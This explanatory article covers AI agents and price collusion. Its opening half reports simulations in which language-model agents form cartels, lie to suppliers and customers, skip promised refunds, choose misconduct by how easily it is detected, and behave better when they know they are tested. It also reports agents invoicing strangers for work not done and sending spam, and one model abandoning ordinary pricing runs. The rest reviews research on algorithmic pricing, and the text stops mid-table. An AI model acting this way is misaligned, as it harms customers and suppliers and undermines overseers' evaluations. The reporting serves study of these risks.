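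Andon Labs first raised the alarm about Opus 4.6. It found the model "highly motivated to win" and reported that it colluded on prices, lied to suppliers and lied to customers about refunds, according to Inc. The model promised one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that firm, and got a 40% discount, according to Claude World. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel. The model's review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes.

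The agent's handling of refunds closely followed its objective. Paying a $3.50 refund reduces the final balance by $3.50. Losing a customer afterwards reduces it only by the purchases that customer would have made within the year, and the balance does not include damage to the company's reputation.

Opus 4.7 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview behaved similarly. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs found no deception of the earlier kind. In one game it agreed to a rival's proposal, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. When it turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

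Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a setback. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Part of the reason may be that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high as Opus 4.8's. If the two models were equally prone to cartels, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive.

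Early in one run, Fable 5 also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In another case, according to NeuronFeed, it refused a rival's invitation in writing while privately planning to match that rival's prices. That would be tacit collusion. Yet Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model chose which acts to refuse based on how easily someone could detect them, rather than how much harm they would do.

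#### Broken truces

In July 2026 Andon Labs put Opus 5 in the Arena with GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the test, describes a game in which all three agents paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks and Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

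Sol had cut its price by one cent a bottle, giving in to the same temptation the two shops faced earlier. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to the agents' "management" and demanded a fine or disqualification. Management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but it never did.

Over all six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, according to TechFeed. After Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi, it kept quiet for a week while both of Kimi's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also started wholesaling on its own initiative and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it ignored refunds as well. The broken agreements show bad faith towards rivals, but customers gain when a cartel breaks down. The missing refunds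 and the wholesale terms would hurt customers.

Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings can be true because Anthropic used its standard audits, whereas the Arena is a long contest in which rivals can make secret deals and nobody enforces the rules.

#### Lying without colluding

None of the three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026 fixed prices, but all of them deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

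Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and its supplier had refused to lower the price. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched this invented price. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments that suppliers had sent by mistake. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Andon Labs says this was the first GPT model it had seen lie to suppliers.

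The table combines these findings with each model's result when it ran a machine alone.

| Model | Final balance | Price-fixing | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Refused invitations | None found |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Yes, less often | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Yes, and proposed it | Yes |
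| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six Arena games | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None reported | None found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Considered and rejected | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None found | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None found | Yes |

### Objections to the tests

#### The agents may know that nothing is real

The models often recognized that they were in a simulation, so their behavior there does not necessarily predict what they would do in a real business, just as people who cheat in a board game do not necessarily cheat at work. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". TechFeed reports Petersson's reply that people can reliably tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can. An agent that mistakes a real customer for a simulated one would treat that customer the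 same way.

Awareness of a test can also make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task that they could pass by taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work on one task, but they suggest that a simulation may overstate misconduct in one model and understate it in another.

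Developers have not settled the matter either. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a close relative of Fable 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a real choice in 43% of the transcripts. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

Tests with real money avoid part of this problem. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, the model Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked them. It then switched to sending invoices, and billed real strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The experimenters voided the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam.

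Results were more mixed in MMM-Bench, where agents ran real companies. Some agents stayed honest under pressure to earn, but others did not. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, which it called "a false statement about identity".

#### The instructions ask only for profit

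An agent told it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance has some reason to conclude that the owner does not care how it makes the money. Opus 4.8 made roughly this argument when it noted that the rules did not forbid price coordination. Andon Labs wrote the instruction this way so agents would know exactly what to optimize. The wording makes scores comparable, but it also means the tests show how agents act when nobody has mentioned honesty.

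The instruction cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra had the same one and never lied. An employee with the same job description would also know that fraud was forbidden, which is the kind of implied term Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield meant. The published results don't show how much a single sentence forbidding lies and cartels would help. A firm could test this at little expense by running the simulation with and without the sentence.

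Losses may affect an agent's behavior as much as its instructions do. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum et al., 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents, many of which went bankrupt. It found that financial pressure can change which tools an agent picks to recover its losses, and that the available tools often included harmful ones, such as dark web markets. An agent that behaves well while its business is profitable may therefore behave differently when it starts losing money.

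#### Human traders bluff too

Buyers often exaggerate their other offers, and some readers of Andon Labs' posts asked why software should meet a higher standard than people. Andon Labs accepts asking for a low price as normal negotiation, but not citing a price history that does not exist. Because models also misstate figures by accident, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

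That careful definition makes the individual examples convincing. The objection is still somewhat persuasive for invented quotes, which many human buyers would consider fair. It is much less persuasive for cartels, which competition law forbids however common they are, or for withholding a refund the agent has promised. Scale also matters, because thousands of firms may use the same model and tell their suppliers similar lies, whereas a human buyer who bluffs has one reputation to lose.

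#### There are few runs

Andon Labs ran each of the September models six times alone and ran them together in four Arena games. Its report on Fable 5 is based on five Arena games and the separate simulations, and the company warns against drawing too much from one evaluation. The small number of runs weakens comparisons between models more than it weakens evidence that a model is capable of something, because a single email with invented prices is enough to show that a model can invent them.

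The posts also quote the most striking examples, but a reader cannot tell from them how often a model lied per negotiation. That rate would be more useful to a firm than the quotations.

### Whether newer models behave better

The table shows no steady trend. Cartels became less common among Claude models with Opus 4.8, returned with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and disappeared with Opus 5.5, which still lied to suppliers. A developer can apparently remove one kind of misconduct while leaving another in place. This is what one would expect if Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 specifically to avoid price-fixing, but the results do not show why the change occurred.

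The absence of cartels in September may also be partly due to which models played. A cartel needs at least two members that agree to join, and each model in those games met only the other two new ones. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations from Fable 5 in games where it never proposed a cartel itself. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 might also accept if a rival kept inviting them. Controlled pricing experiments would test this better than these games because they hold the market fixed and change one thing at a time.

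The scores also don't show that models need to be dishonest to succeed. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model in the table without lying, while Fable 5 colluded and still finished last in its Arena games, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Lying did help in individual deals, where Opus 4.6 got its 40% discount and Opus 5.5 got its invented price. But the models differ in many ways besides honesty, so the amount earned by lying can't be worked out by comparing their balances.

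The two GPT-6 models are the most practical comparison for a firm choosing an agent. Sol earns 93% of what Astra does for about an eighth of the fees, so a manager who looked only at those figures would switch to Sol. But Sol lies to its suppliers, and the manager couldn't tell that from the balance or the bill.

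## How learning algorithms come to charge high prices

The vending agents that fixed prices did so by email, so Andon Labs could read their agreements. Simpler pricing algorithms use only past prices and their own profits, and they cannot send messages. In simulated markets, they still often end up charging well above the competitive price, and economists disagree about why. One explanation is that the algorithms have learned to punish undercutting, in which case high prices should persist even against a shrewd rival. Another is that they have failed to find a profitable price cut, in which case a better algorithm could bring prices down.

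### When a high price can last

In the two-shop market, each shop takes 120 per round when both charge 4, and a shop that undercuts the other takes 180 for that round. Suppose that after any undercutting, both shops charge 2 and each take 60 per round from then on, a rule economists call a grim trigger.

Let C be a firm's profit when both keep the price high, D its profit in the round when it undercuts, and N its profit at the competitive price. The discount factor δ is what a dollar in the next round is worth today. A 95% chance of another round has the same effect as a δ of 0.95. Keeping the price high forever is worth C/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). A firm therefore does at least as well by keeping the price high if

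δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

For the two shops, the threshold is (180 − 120)/(180 − 60), or 0.5. With δ at 0.95, charging 4 forever is worth 2,400, while undercutting is worth 1,320. The threshold in Normann and colleagues' experiment was two thirds because their algorithm punished for only one round. More competitors also raise the threshold. If three shops shared the same 60 customers, each would take 80 at the high price, the highest competitive price would fall to 1, and the threshold would be 0.63.

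The condition establishes only that a high price can last once both shops charge it. The shops still have to arrive at the same high price, and both 3 and 4 meet the condition. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) cites economists who doubt that competitors can settle on one price and one punishment without communicating illegally.

### Two Q-learners in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning algorithms set prices against each other. Q-learning works by trial and error, updating an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation.

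Each firm in their market sells its own version of a product that costs 1 to make. The share of potential customers who buy from firm 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, 2 stands for the quality of the products, and 0.25 for how different they are. The final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Economists call this logit demand. The competitive price is 1.473, at which each firm sells to 47% of potential customers and earns 0.223 per potential customer. The monopoly price is 1.925, at which each sells to 36% and earns 0.338. If its rival charges 1.925, a firm's most profitable price is about 1.66, which earns it 0.41 for one period. The threshold for δ is then about 0.39, far below the 0.95 in the experiment, so a high price can last.

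The algorithms choose among 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They remember only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates to learn. In each period, an algorithm looks up the current situation and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. It then revises that one estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

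The learning rate α controls how quickly new experience replaces old. Suppose α is 0.15, the discount factor is 0.95, the old estimate is 5, the period's profit is 0.34 and the best estimate in the new situation is 6. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6), or about 5.16. Because the formula includes the value of the new situation, a price cut that raises profit today but starts a price war can still get a low estimate.

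An algorithm also tests its estimates by picking a price at random with probability e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far. With β at 0.000004, the setting Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 periods and fewer than 2% after a million.

#### What the algorithms learned

Calvano and colleagues ended a run once neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the result with a profit-gain index:

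profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain index is 0% at the competitive price and 100% at the monopoly price. The experiments covered 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 runs each, and the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. At the main setting it was 85%, so each firm earned about 0.32 per period instead of the 0.223 it would have earned at the competitive price. The gain was smaller in more complicated markets but rarely came close to zero.

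| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm with half the other's costs | 76% |
| Large random changes in demand | 70% |
| A competitor that enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Firms that care little about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The researchers did not treat high prices alone as proof that the algorithms were colluding. Following the economist Joseph Harrington, they reserved the word "collusion" for firms that use a reward-punishment scheme, in which rivals respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable. To test for such a scheme, they let two algorithms settle and then forced one to undercut the other for a single period.

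When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price in pairs that had settled at 1.78, the other cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the firm that made it by 3 to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both algorithms cut further before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not do this.

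Profits also fell close to the competitive level when the algorithms were short-sighted or had no memory. We would expect this if the threat of punishment keeps prices high, because an algorithm without memory cannot punish a rival for an earlier price cut.

#### Taking turns

Real firms seldom change their prices at the same moment. Klein therefore had two Q-learners take turns setting prices, so that each responded to a price its rival could not change until the next turn. The only input each needed was its rival's current price, not the past prices of both.

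When the algorithms had few prices to choose from, they often settled on a constant high price and punished undercutting. As the number of possible prices grew, they more often fell into cycles, undercutting each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price. The cycles kept average prices above the competitive level, but they were generally not an equilibrium, so at least one firm could have earned more by changing its strategy. The cycles therefore count as collusion only under a looser definition than Harrington's.

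### Learning that takes too long

The runs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment took between 400,000 and several million periods to settle, with an average of 850,000 at a middle setting. If firms changed their prices every 15 minutes, 850,000 periods would take about 24 years.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate that at a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds at most 0.1% to the present value of its profits. During those 165 periods, the algorithms pick nearly all their prices at random. They still earn more than the competitive profit, but only because 13 of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price.

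The figure of 165 periods overstates the problem if periods are short. A firm that discounted the future by 5% every 15 minutes would value tomorrow's profit at less than 1% of today's, and no real firm is that impatient. Den Boer and colleagues therefore also tried discount factors much closer to 1. In a simplified market with two prices, the share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium then fell toward zero. With 15 prices, the profit gain stayed between 70% and 90%, but it dropped much more when they centered the price range on the competitive price.

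Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle, and that a firm could train its algorithm in a simulation before using it. To test the second idea, they paired trained algorithms with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Den Boer and colleagues object that an algorithm cannot learn from a simulation what real customers will pay. The programmers also had to know the profits from every pair of prices to set the algorithms' starting estimates, which a real firm would not know.

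More advanced algorithms may need less time because they can apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) finds that pricing systems based on neural networks also learn to charge high prices and that their behavior fits a reward-punishment scheme.

### Prices that the algorithms never test properly

Ordinary Q-learning updates only the profit estimate for the price it has just charged. Suppose two firms both charge 1.925 and each earns 0.338. An algorithm could also calculate that it would have earned 0.41 by charging 1.66 while its rival charged 1.925, and update its estimate for 1.66 too. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) tested this change, which they call synchronous learning, on algorithms that maximize only the current period's profit. Prices fell to the competitive level, according to Lopes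 de Moraes and De Losso's *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026).

This is strong evidence that short-sighted algorithms charge high prices by mistake, since they have no reason to pass up a price cut that would be profitable today. It is weaker evidence about patient algorithms, for which a high price can be the right choice. Synchronous learning also requires the firm to know or estimate how many customers it would have had at prices it did not charge.

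Algorithms can also make this mistake because their price experiments are synchronized. Suppose two shops' programs take no account of each other, and both happen to try 4 one week and 3 the next. Each records takings of 120 and then 90, and treats 4 as the better price. Neither program tries charging 3 while the other charges 4, which would have earned it 180. Klein describes simulations by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which this happened to algorithms that took no account of rivals. It required fairly predictable demand, because random swings in sales put the experiments out of sync. The firms in such a market don't reward or punish each other, and economists sometimes call the result "collusion by mistake".

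### A closer look at the price wars

A price war after a forced price cut may look like punishment even when it isn't part of a strategy that protects the high price. Den Boer and colleagues construct an example with two firms, A and B, and two prices. Both firms charge the low price if only A charged it in the previous period, and otherwise charge the high price. If an experimenter forces A to undercut B once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. But A never responds when B undercuts it, so B could charge the low price forever and keep the extra profit. Prices stay high only because B's rule never has it undercut A.

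Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for this kind of problem in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, switched off the learning and examined the resulting strategies. The original result held up. When they forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs. Prices nearly always recovered, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

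They then forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, much as it had when it was undercut. Epivent and Lambin (2024) had already found the same pattern. In theory, a rule that starts a price war when a rival raises its price can be part of an equilibrium, but economists have not documented such a rule in human cartels.

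Their mechanical explanation is that, with learning off, the last two prices completely determine the next two. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of algorithms, all 225 possible price combinations eventually led to the same prices or the same short cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found this in 92% of their runs, but they took it as evidence that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation.

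Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each algorithm against a program that started at a high price and followed a grim-trigger strategy. If the algorithms had learned to value cooperation, they should have kept the price high, but 77% of them undercut the program within four periods and set off a permanent price war.

Finally, they calculated the most profitable strategy against each algorithm, including strategies with many price changes. Switching to it would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stay high because the algorithms stop experimenting before they find more profitable strategies. They suggest that this is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which neither algorithm receives data that would reveal its mistake.

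Calvano and colleagues' figures are hard to reconcile with this. In about half of the runs at their main setting, each algorithm's choices were the best response to the other's strategy in the situations that arose, and the average loss from imperfect choices was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe this check covered only single price changes, not longer plans. They also trained their algorithms somewhat differently. When they followed the original stopping rule, the best strategy still gained 10.4%, in a test of only five pairs.

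In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues defended their interpretation by distinguishing genuine collusion from spurious high prices, which persist because an algorithm has not learned that cutting its price would be profitable. They classed their results as genuine collusion because price wars followed undercutting and because prices depended on how much weight the algorithms gave to future profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's evidence suggests that a pair of algorithms can fit both categories at once, because the rival's response deters a one-period price cut but a longer-term plan would still be profitable.

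### Whether firms would choose such algorithms

A firm can use an algorithm other than Q-learning. den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a standard algorithm that picks prices at random but favors those that have earned more. They compared the two algorithms using a version of the profit-gain index that counts discounted profits from the first period on. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each scored 0.49. If one firm switched to Exp3, its score rose to 0.62 and its rival's fell to 0.26. The rival would then do better by switching too, and both would score 0.37.

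The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* adds that the experiments commit competitors to using the same algorithm with the same settings and starting at the same time. Firms might need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this. The paper concludes that competition authorities have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out a cartel or program them to collude. There is also no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024).

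In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) made the choice of algorithm part of the experiment. They trained 1,000 Q-learning strategies in pairs and sorted them by how well they cooperated with their training partners and how well they performed against an opponent that exploited them. Each firm then chose a type of strategy and how fast it would keep learning, and played 10,000 periods against an opponent it had not trained with, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues looked for pairs of choices that neither firm would want to change.

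They found one such equilibrium with a profit gain of about 70% and another with about 50% when both firms had a cost of 1. So trained algorithms can reach high prices with an unfamiliar rival within months, even when each firm chooses its strategy selfishly. But when one firm's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, collusion did not last, because the lower-cost firm earned more by competing. Calvano and colleagues had found a large profit gain with an even bigger cost difference, but they gave both firms identical algorithms. Collusion was also weaker in shorter games and when the algorithms started with pessimistic estimates of future profits.

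These results depend on the algorithms continuing to learn. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms that had not trained together and switched learning off, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Algorithms apparently retain little collusion when they enter a new market, but they can rebuild some if they keep learning.

Luo and colleagues also found that partners trained together could exceed 80% with little or no further learning. Investigators might therefore treat immediate cooperation between two firms' algorithms as a sign of earlier coordination. The study's main weakness is that each firm knew its rival's costs and chose from a short list of Q-learning strategies, whereas a firm in a real market could use a completely different algorithm.

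### Fast pricing against a slow rival

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, describe how prices can rise without punishment. In their model, firms can change prices at different speeds, and a faster firm uses software that responds to its rival's price. According to Klein's summary, competitors choose different speeds of their own accord, which creates a leader and a follower, and both charge higher prices and earn higher profits.

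An invented example shows why. Two firms have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 40 − 10 × its own price + 10 × its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4. Now suppose one firm changes its price once a week and the other changes its price within minutes.

| | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either firm, same speed | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Slow firm | 6 | 30 | 180 |
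| Fast firm | 5 | 50 | 250 |

When the slow firm charges 6, the fast firm earns the most by charging 5. If the slow firm also cut its price to 5 and the fast firm didn't react, the slow firm would earn 200. But the fast firm would drop to 4.5 almost at once, and the slow firm would earn only 175. The slow firm therefore has little to gain from cutting its price, and stays at 6.

The fast firm charges whatever earns the most at that moment, and would do the same on its last day in business, so it does not have to give up any profit to discipline its rival. The firms are not colluding by Harrington's definition, even though both charge prices above the competitive level. A ban on punishment strategies would therefore have no effect, but a rule that made both firms set prices at the same time would bring the price back to 4. The high prices also do not depend on lengthy trial and error, so the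 objection that Q-learning is too slow does not apply.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can approach the monopoly level even if neither firm's strategy contains a threat and both firms try to maximize their own revenue. The paper's abstract appears in Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture*.

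In this model, one seller first adopts a no-regret learning algorithm, which guarantees that in the long run it will earn about as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. A second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it. Prices end up high as long as the second seller earns at least what it would get by pricing at random. This holds even if the second seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never responds to the first.

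If the shops in the two-shop market can charge any number of cents, the competitive price is at most 2 cents. Suppose the second shop charges $4.00 on 60% of days and $1.99 on the rest, regardless of what its rival does. The first shop's best single price is $3.99, which wins all 60 customers on the days when the second shop is expensive and earns about $144 a day on average. Charging $1.98 would win every customer every day but earn only about $119. A no-regret algorithm therefore learns to charge about $3.99. The second shop wins all the customers on its cheap days and averages about $48 a day, far more than it would earn at the competitive price. Customers pay an average of $3.19.

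The second shop could earn more for a while by charging $3.98 every day, but the algorithm would soon learn to undercut it. That prospect deters the second shop, even though the algorithm has no rule for punishing anyone. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that some pairs of such strategies form an equilibrium, so better optimization by either firm would not necessarily lower prices. Their result therefore differs from the failed learning that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found.

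They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include strategies without explicit threats. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* already uses the term for any supracompetitive prices that algorithms produce. That usage covers everything that harms customers in these experiments, but also two programs that happened to run their price tests in the same week. Harrington's definition excludes such accidents, as well as the fast firm and the two shops at $3.99 and $1.99.

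## Prices set by language models

The Q-learning algorithms started with no knowledge of markets and needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices. A language model's training text already covers discounts, price wars and monopolies, so the model can set a plausible price on its first day. Firms also steer it with instructions in ordinary words instead of a formula to maximize, and a small change of wording can change the price.

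### GPT-4 in the Q-learners' market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) first tested whether language models could set prices competently. They ran each of five models three times, for 300 periods per run, in a market with only one seller. Only the June 2023 version of GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in every run. Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs, writing in one that its advice could "potentially manipulate prices".

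GPT-4 has no memory between periods, so it wrote down plans and insights that went into its next prompt. When Fish and colleagues erased these notes, it reached the monopoly price in 6 of 12 runs, compared with 12 of 12 with the notes.

Two GPT-4 agents then set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each agent saw its cost, its own notes, and a record of up to 100 periods showing both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. Neither agent was given the demand formula or told that its rival was also software. Unlike the vending agents that formed cartels by email, these two could not send messages.

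Fish and colleagues told both agents to maximize long-run profit and explore different strategies, and tested two endings to these instructions. In one, they repeated the profit goal and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times for 300 periods. The table shows averages for the last 50 periods, with profits per 100 potential customers.

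| Model and wording | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting hint | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, undercutting hint and told to prefer early profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4, profit reminder | Higher, at times above 1.92 | Near monopoly level |
| GPT-5.2, profit reminder | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 |

When Fish and colleagues asked agents given each wording whether a lower price would usually sell more units, all of them answered yes. The hint therefore gave GPT-4 no new information, but it apparently changed what the agents focused on.

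When one agent had the profit reminder and its rival had the hint, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the reminder charged more than its rival and earned less. A firm might therefore prefer the hint if it expects its rival to use the reminder, even though both firms would earn more if both used the reminder.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, the newest model in their study. Despite two years of progress in language models, it still set prices above the competitive level. They also report that a follow-up study found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

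### Auctions and output

Fish and colleagues also had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid, so competition should have pushed bids up to the item's full value. When the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid well below that value, and each earned an average profit per round of 11.5% of the item's value. The average profit was 0.6% when the instructions mentioned instead that higher bids win more often.

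In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, firms run by language models sell several goods and adjust how they divide their resources across those goods. Individual firms came to monopolize particular goods without being told to collude. The firms remembered earlier rounds but could not communicate directly, according to *Institutional AI* (2026), which uses the same setting. Specializing in a good is closer to choosing a product range than to setting a price, and it would be harder to reverse in a real industry. Specialization alone does not prove collusion, because firms may be making what they can produce most cheaply.

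### Stated fears of a price war

The agents' notes may help explain why prices stayed high. Fish and colleagues split the GPT-4 agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit reminder.

Fish and colleagues tested whether a model's stated reasons affect its choices. They reset the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. They also erased the agent's other notes in both tests, but this cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

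The price wars that the agents expected were mostly mild. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profit reminder cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period. If the rival's lower price lasted, the agent's total cut would eventually reach about 2 cents. In this market, a firm that permanently cut its price from 1.80 to 1.70 would still earn about 6% more after its rival's 2-cent cut. The estimates of how agents respond come from price changes that the agents made on their own, and a sudden large cut might provoke a stronger response. But if they are roughly right, the expectation of retaliation did more to keep prices high than retaliation itself. An agent that never makes a lasting price cut gets no evidence that it overestimates retaliation, so this would be another self-confirming equilibrium.

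### What the agent can see

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) show in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the information an agent receives can matter as much as its instructions. They used a market like that of the two shops, where all customers buy from the cheaper seller.

In one version, the agent was given all recent prices, including its rival's, and chose a new price each period. Two such agents kept prices high, and customers received only 15% of the total gains from trade. In another version, the agent was given only a summary of its own results, and every 25 or 50 periods it set the probabilities that a program used to pick each price. When two of these agents competed, prices fell until customers received 95% of the gains.

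To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agent gave probabilities instead of a single price. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the gap between the actual and competitive prices. At least 96% of the agents' notes discussed how to handle the rival when the agents had full histories and could see the rival's price, compared with at most 6% when they had summaries and could not see it.

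The agents that saw only summaries also did well against older pricing algorithms. They earned 71 to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting the older algorithms while those were still learning. So a firm can have a good reason to adopt a language model even if doing so never raises prices. Because each query costs money, firms selling low-value goods may prefer the version that queries the model only every 25 periods.

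A rival can exploit an agent that holds its price high. In one run, an algorithm that used the language model's price as an input kept its own price just below it and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped holding its price high, and both prices fell.

### When both sellers ask the same model

Competing firms may also buy advice from the same AI company. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyzes this case mathematically, without experiments on actual models.

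In one model, two sellers each choose a high or a low price on the advice of the same language model. In one example, each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. The language model has two parameters. Its propensity is the probability that it favors the high price in a given round, and this preference is the same for both sellers. Its output fidelity is the probability that each seller's recommendation matches that preference. Fidelity is lower when the model's output is more random or when sellers sometimes ignore the advice.

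The AI company periodically retrains the model on the sellers' results. If sellers have earned more on average from high-price recommendations than from low-price ones, the model's propensity to recommend high prices rises. The table shows the average profits when the propensity is 50%.

| Fidelity | Profit after a high-price recommendation | Profit after a low-price recommendation | Effect of retraining |
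|---|---|---|---|
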